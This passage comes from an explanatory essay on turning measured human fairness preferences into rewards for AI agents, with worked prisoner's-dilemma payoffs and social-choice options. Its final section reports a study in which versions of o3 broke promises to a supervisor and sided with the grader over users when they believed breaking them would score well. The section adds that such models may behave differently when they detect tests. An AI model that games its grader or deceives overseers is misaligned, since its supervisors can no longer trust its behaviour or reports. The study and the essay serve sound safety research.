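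Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, concede that written rewards are simple and cannot adapt to different users' needs. They propose combining them with reward models learned from human preferences. The written part would be a foundation that anyone can inspect, and the learned part would adjust the agent's behaviour to particular users' moral preferences.

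The proposal is argued for rather than tested by experiment, and much depends on how a designer combines the two parts. The simplest way is to add them, as in the reward of game points minus a penalty. The penalty must then exceed the most the agent could gain by breaking the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer can read that amount off the payoff table. A learned reward has no such table, and its scores can be unreliable in situations unlike those the raters saw, so a penalty that was large enough in testing may be too small later. A designer who wants the rule to hold regardless could make it a constraint on the agent's actions. The agent would then follow the rule even where, as in Defective Coordination, breaking it would leave everyone better off.

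## What happens when an estimated utility is maximised as a reward

Economists who fit a utility function expect people to follow it only loosely. Reward training pushes an agent to follow it far more closely. A small difference between two estimates can therefore reverse what the agent does, and a flaw that barely showed in the data can consistently affect its behaviour.

### One decision, several rewards

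In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose the other player has already cooperated. The agent can cooperate too, which gives each player 3 points, or defect, which gives the agent 4 points and the other player nothing. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 4 − 4β. The agent therefore cooperates if β is above 0.25, defects if it is below, and is indifferent at 0.25.

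| Reward | Score for 3 each | Score for 4 and 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own points** | 3 | 4 | Defect |
| **Both players' points** | 6 | 4 | Cooperate |
| **Own points minus a penalty of 3** | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| **Beta of 0.331 (meta-analysis)** | 3 | 2.68 | Cooperate |
| **Beta of 0.24 (Tilburg)** | 3 | 3.04 | Defect |
| **Beta of 0.24 and kappa of 0.10 (Tilburg)** | 3.30 | 3.04 | Cooperate |

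Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral rewards in the second and third rows by hand, and each favours cooperation by 2 points. Under the estimated weights, the gap between cooperating and defecting is a few tenths or hundredths of a point.

The fifth row misuses the Tilburg estimate, because van Leeuwen and Alger estimated that beta together with a kappa of 0.10. Putting kappa back restores cooperation. For a second mover who is sure that the other player will cooperate, their formula gives cooperation an advantage of

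(1 − 0.10) × (3 − 4) + 0.24 × 4 + 0.10 × (2 × 3 − 4 − 0) = −0.90 + 0.96 + 0.20 = 0.26

The final 0.20 is the Kantian gain, and it assumes that the agent would also cooperate when moving first. If the agent would defect when moving first, two copies of it would never reach this decision, so the gain disappears and the advantage shrinks to 0.06. The 0.06 remains only because the formula lowers the weight on the agent's own payoff to make room for kappa but leaves beta unchanged.

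The agent's opening move depends in turn on how many players it expects to return cooperation. With the Tilburg weights, it cooperates only if it expects at least 40% to do so, but the Tilburg participants expected 28% on average. The problem is worse for the Kantian formula that Lu and colleagues used as a training target, which has a kappa of 0.5 and no beta. Under that formula, returning cooperation scores half a point more than defecting if the agent would open with cooperation, and half a point less if it would not.

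The meta-analysis is also unreliable here. Nunnari and Pozzi's 95% interval for the mean beta is entirely above the threshold of 0.25, but the interval in their July version, 0.212 to 0.366, includes it. The unweighted mean of the later set of estimates is 0.25, and the median is 0.26. An agent with their average beta for games with two active players, 0.23, defects, while one with their average for one-person choices, 0.37, cooperates. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, 30% of people have a beta of exactly 0.25, so the formula makes no prediction for them.

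Small changes to the payoffs matter as much. If defecting yields 4.5 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to one third, and the agent with the mean beta of 0.331 defects because doing so raises its utility by about a hundredth of a point.

### Levelling down

Alpha causes a different kind of trouble. Suppose an agent with the meta-analysis's mean alpha of 0.467 can choose 4 points for each player, or 5 for itself and 10 for the other. The equal split scores 4, and the unequal one scores

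5 − 0.467 × 5 = 2.67

so the agent picks the equal split, which leaves both players with less. Philosophers call this levelling down. Any alpha above 0.2 leads to the same choice. If the other player stood to receive more than 15.7 points, the agent would give up its own 5 to make sure that both got nothing.

Most people don't behave this way. When Charness and Rabin's participants could raise someone else's payoff from 400 to 750 at no cost to themselves, 69% did so, even though it left them with less than the other person. An agent with any positive alpha would always refuse. The median alpha in the meta-analysis, 0.12, is low enough for an agent to accept the 5 and 10, so whether the agent destroys value here depends on whether its designer uses the mean or the median. If the mean partly reflects retaliation in ultimatum games, an agent that uses it would also be punishing someone who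 had done nothing wrong.

Setting alpha to zero would stop the levelling down, but it would also remove the agent's reason to punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt used this punishment to explain cooperation in groups.

### Learning agents that disliked inequality

An early experiment with artificial agents produced both effects. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used the Fehr-Schmidt formula as a reward for agents that learned by trial and error in two simple video games. Five agents collected apples worth 1 point each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch never grows back once all its apples are picked. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Any agent could fine another 50 points by giving up 1 point of its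 own.

Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues point out that rewarding the group's total tends to produce lazy agents, because each one receives credit for work that others did.

Agents averse to being ahead solved Cleanup. An agent that ate while others went without could reduce its penalty by clearing waste, and in groups of five such agents, two did most of the cleaning. Aversion to being behind didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, however, a single agent that disliked being behind could protect the orchard by fining those who overpicked, while aversion to being ahead helped only slightly.

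Each solution had a drawback. The Harvest agents spent huge amounts of their collective reward on fines. The agents that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit, so their solution worked only when most of the group shared the trait. In a separate two-player game, agents that disliked being behind pressed a button to remove a richer player's apples, even though they gained no apples themselves.

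The inequality terms may have helped partly by making learning easier, however well they describe human fairness. Overpicking is rewarded immediately but does its damage later, which makes the connection hard to learn. A penalty for inequality comes while the overpicking is still happening, so it acts as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

The best results came with an alpha of 5, about eleven times the human mean, and a beta of 0.05, less than a sixth of the human mean. These values aren't directly comparable with the human ones. Players collect apples at different moments, so the formula compares running totals in which older apples count for less over time, and it subtracts the penalty at every step. If an apple's contribution shrank by 5% per step, the penalties for being one apple ahead would eventually add up to 20 times the first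 one. A beta of 0.05 would then reduce the reward by about 1 point in total, which is at the limit of what Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible for people. A designer who uses a published beta from a single choice in a long task therefore has to recalculate it.

Later work addresses two of the method's limitations. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) adapts this kind of reward to situations where players have unequal opportunities and equal rewards may not be fair. The 2018 agents could also see everyone's running totals, which real agents rarely can. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for ways to sustain cooperation without that information.

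### What training does to noise

Reward training for language models has a counterpart to lambda. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalty helps to preserve the quality of the model's language and keeps its answers close to the kind on which the reward is reliable.

Let q be the original model's probability of cooperating in the dilemma and p the trained model's. Training then tries to maximise

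average reward − τ × [p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if p equals q and grows as they move apart. The weight τ (tau) sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × exp[(R_C − R_D) / τ]

where R_C and R_D are the rewards for cooperating and defecting. If the original model is equally likely to do either, this is exactly the logit rule, with tau in place of lambda. The same solution holds for any number of possible answers, and *EXACT* (2026) credits it to a 2023 paper by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. It describes the ideal result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective.

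The table gives the probability of cooperating for the two betas from the first table, without kappa and with q at one half.

| Tau or lambda | Beta of 0.331 | Beta of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 58% | 49% |
| **0.1** | 96% | 40% |
| **0.01** | 100% | 2% |
| **No noise** | 100% | 0% |

With a lambda of 1, an observer would need hundreds of decisions to tell the two values of beta apart. Without noise, an agent with one value always cooperates and an agent with the other never does. A difference in beta that hardly affects a person's behaviour can therefore reverse the behaviour of an agent that maximises the estimated utility.

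Developers can also remove noise after training. Lu and colleagues ran their agents at the default temperature of 1, at which a model chooses each answer with the probability it has learned. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so an agent that cooperates 58% of the time at a temperature of 1 would cooperate every time.

The parallel with lambda fails when the original model already strongly favours one choice, because the penalty pulls choices towards what the model did before, while human noise pulls them towards 50:50. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation in 98% of Lu and colleagues' dilemmas. If a developer gave such a model a reward with a beta of 0.24 and a tau of 0.1, it would still cooperate 97% of the time, although the reward favours defecting. Even with a tau of 0.01, it would cooperate 47% of the time.

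Keeping tau high to preserve the human level of inconsistency is a poor way to copy people. Some of the noise in the estimates reflects motives that the formula leaves out, such as norms and reactions to wording. Choosing at random does not restore those motives, and it hides that the formula gives the two options almost the same utility.

### One reward for people who differ

Even precise estimates would not solve the problem that people want different things. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that once a system's decisions affect several people, aligning it means deciding how to combine their conflicting preferences. The three types of student in Zurich, for example, have different preferences that a designer could choose from or combine. In the first session, the strongly altruistic 41% had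 a beta of 0.463, the moderately altruistic 47% had 0.130 and the behindness-averse 12% had −0.147. If we leave out their responses to kindness, only the first type would cooperate in the dilemma.

The simplest option is to average the weights, which gives a beta of 0.233 and an agent that always defects. The representative agent that Bruhin and colleagues fitted to the same choices had a beta of 0.261 and would always cooperate. Including the response to a kind move raises the average to 0.315, and that agent also cooperates. Whether it cooperates or defects, the agent treats everyone identically, and a large group disagrees with it.

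The argument for averaging people's weights is strong. If each person's score is a weighted sum of an option's features, as in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent that follows the average weights without noise maximises the average of everyone's scores. It also never overrules a unanimous preference, because an option that everyone scores higher has a higher average score. But averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, since an altruist who reports a beta of 3 instead of 0.463 moves the average much further.

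Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled choices, as developers commonly do with human ratings, is a different procedure with weaker guarantees. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) describe proofs that a linear reward fitted in the usual way can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. One reason is that a linear reward can produce only some rankings. If the only feature is the size of a gift, it can rank the largest gift first or the smallest, but never a moderate one, even if everyone likes that best. Nasipuri and colleagues' method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by only 16% on a set of real ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that pooling can give minorities less influence than their numbers warrant.

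A mixture keeps the types separate. The agent draws a type at random according to the population shares and acts on that type's weights, so it cooperates 41% of the time, as the Zurich types would. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this kind of rule a random dictatorship and prove that nobody can gain from it by misreporting their preferences. However, how the agent treats a person depends on which type it happens to draw. In one decision out of eight, it would act on the preferences of people who pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who has more than they do.

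Giving each user an agent with that user's own weights avoids the lottery, if the developer can measure the weights well enough. But the decision also affects the other player, who has no say in the weights. The behindness-averse students had an alpha of 0.437, so their agents would choose 4 each over 5 for the student and 10 for the other player. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that limit how much any person or group may lose. A designer could combine such a limit with personal weights, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

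The remaining option is a bargain, in which each side gets its way on the decisions that matter most to it. Suppose the agent faces the dilemma and a second choice, between 3 each and 5 for itself with nothing for the other player. The strong altruist prefers sharing in both, by 0.85 and 0.32 points, while the moderate altruist prefers taking more in both, by 0.48 and 1.35. If the agent tosses a coin each time, each side gets on average half of what it could gain. If the agent shares in the dilemma and takes the 5 in the second choice, each side gets nearly three quarters.

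Bargaining requires information about how strongly people feel, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one rule is safe from misreporting, but it takes a separate vote on each decision and ignores the strength of people's preferences, so it cannot produce this trade. The outcome of a bargain also depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree, which gives more power to those who would lose least from a breakdown. A bargain protects only the people who take part in it, and in this example both sides are choosing how to treat a third person, who gets nothing in the second decision.

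### Measured preferences as moral standards

All of these options build a moral standard from people's measured weights. One argument for doing so is that otherwise a few designers would choose the numbers themselves. Measured weights at least come from many people who gave up real money, and anyone can check them. A designer who has settled on a principle such as "care more about whoever has less" can also use them to decide how much more.

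The case against using an estimated utility as a reward is that people make choices they would not defend. The estimates reflect spite, retaliation and a good deal of self-interest, and some of the choices behind them depend on excuses such as not knowing who gets hurt. The perspective is also wrong, because alpha and beta describe how a participant feels about their own money compared with someone else's. An agent has no money of its own, so the designer has to substitute the user's payoff, and the agent then acts enviously on the user's behalf whether or not the user feels any envy.

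A second literature uses the term "inequality aversion" for something else. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021), in *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, review estimates for this social welfare function:

W = Σ c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here c is each person's consumption, the sum runs over everyone in society, and a logarithm replaces the fraction if η (eta) equals 1. Eta measures how much total consumption society should give up for a more equal distribution. Suppose a policy takes a dollar from someone who consumes $5,000 to give to someone who consumes $1,000, but administration uses up part of it. With an eta of 0.5, the policy is worthwhile if at least 45 cents arrives. The minimum falls to 20 cents with an eta of 1 and 4 cents with an eta of 2.

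This function counts everyone alike, including the person choosing. Because it rises with anyone's consumption, it never levels down. It ranks 5 and 10 above 4 each whatever the value of eta, and in the dilemma it ranks 3 each above 4 and 0 as long as eta is not negative. Del Campo and colleagues set aside Fehr and Schmidt's kind of inequality aversion as irrelevant to their question. Estimates of eta also can't be used as values of beta. Del Campo and colleagues find that studies of tax systems and income distributions mostly imply an eta between 1 and 2, and an agent given such a value as its beta would be willing to throw away its own money to reduce its lead.

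The welfare function is the better starting point for a reward that is meant to be impartial, but designers still have to decide where the numbers should come from. Most estimates of eta rely on what Del Campo and colleagues call "revealed ethics", the assumption that existing policies or people's choices reflect what is right. They call this assumption heroic, since existing policies may be bad. They still consider the estimates useful, because such policies are not necessarily bad and a government may want to apply the same standard in different areas.

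Studies of foreign aid usually imply an eta below 1, lower than most studies of domestic policy. One possible reason is that donors care less about foreigners. If so, an agent built on the lower figure would inherit that partiality even though no term in its reward refers to nationality. An alternative is to derive limits on eta from ethical principles, but the review found only three studies that do this, and none set a clear upper limit.

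The objections are much weaker when a designer uses measured preferences to predict what other people will do. An agent deciding whether to trust a stranger needs to know how often strangers repay trust, regardless of how often they should. Lu and colleagues separated prediction from values in their training examples by taking expectations from the Tilburg participants and choosing the utility function themselves.

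### Learning to please the grader

So far this section has assumed that the agent pursues whatever the reward measures. An agent may instead learn to do whatever it predicts will score well. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the scoring rule rewards what the designer wants, so ordinary training cannot show which one the agent has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish seeking reward from caring about honesty or about what developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs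 and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. If a model cares about honesty itself, or about what its developers want, learning that the grader rewards something else should not make it less honest.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

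| | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 9% is the striking figure, because it shows that the model became honest when it believed honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where refusing to falsify regulatory reports had bad consequences for the model. On questions of coding style, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

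This makes training on more varied games a less effective remedy. A model that infers what the grader rewards will get top marks in all of them, including Defective Coordination. It will also do well on moral tests if it detects that they are tests, and it may behave differently in situations it classifies as unscored.

The evidence comes from a large model trained on many tasks. Tennant and colleagues' small model, which answered without reasoning, is unlikely to have learned to represent a grader. The risk grows when designers apply moral rewards to more capable models that already reason about how people will score them.

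The same method could test a moral reward. A designer could train one copy of the finished agent on documents in which graders reward an agent's own points, and another on documents in which they reward both players' points. Each copy would then choose between 3 points for each player and 4 points for itself. If the first copy defects and the second cooperates, the agent's cooperation depends on what it believes graders reward.
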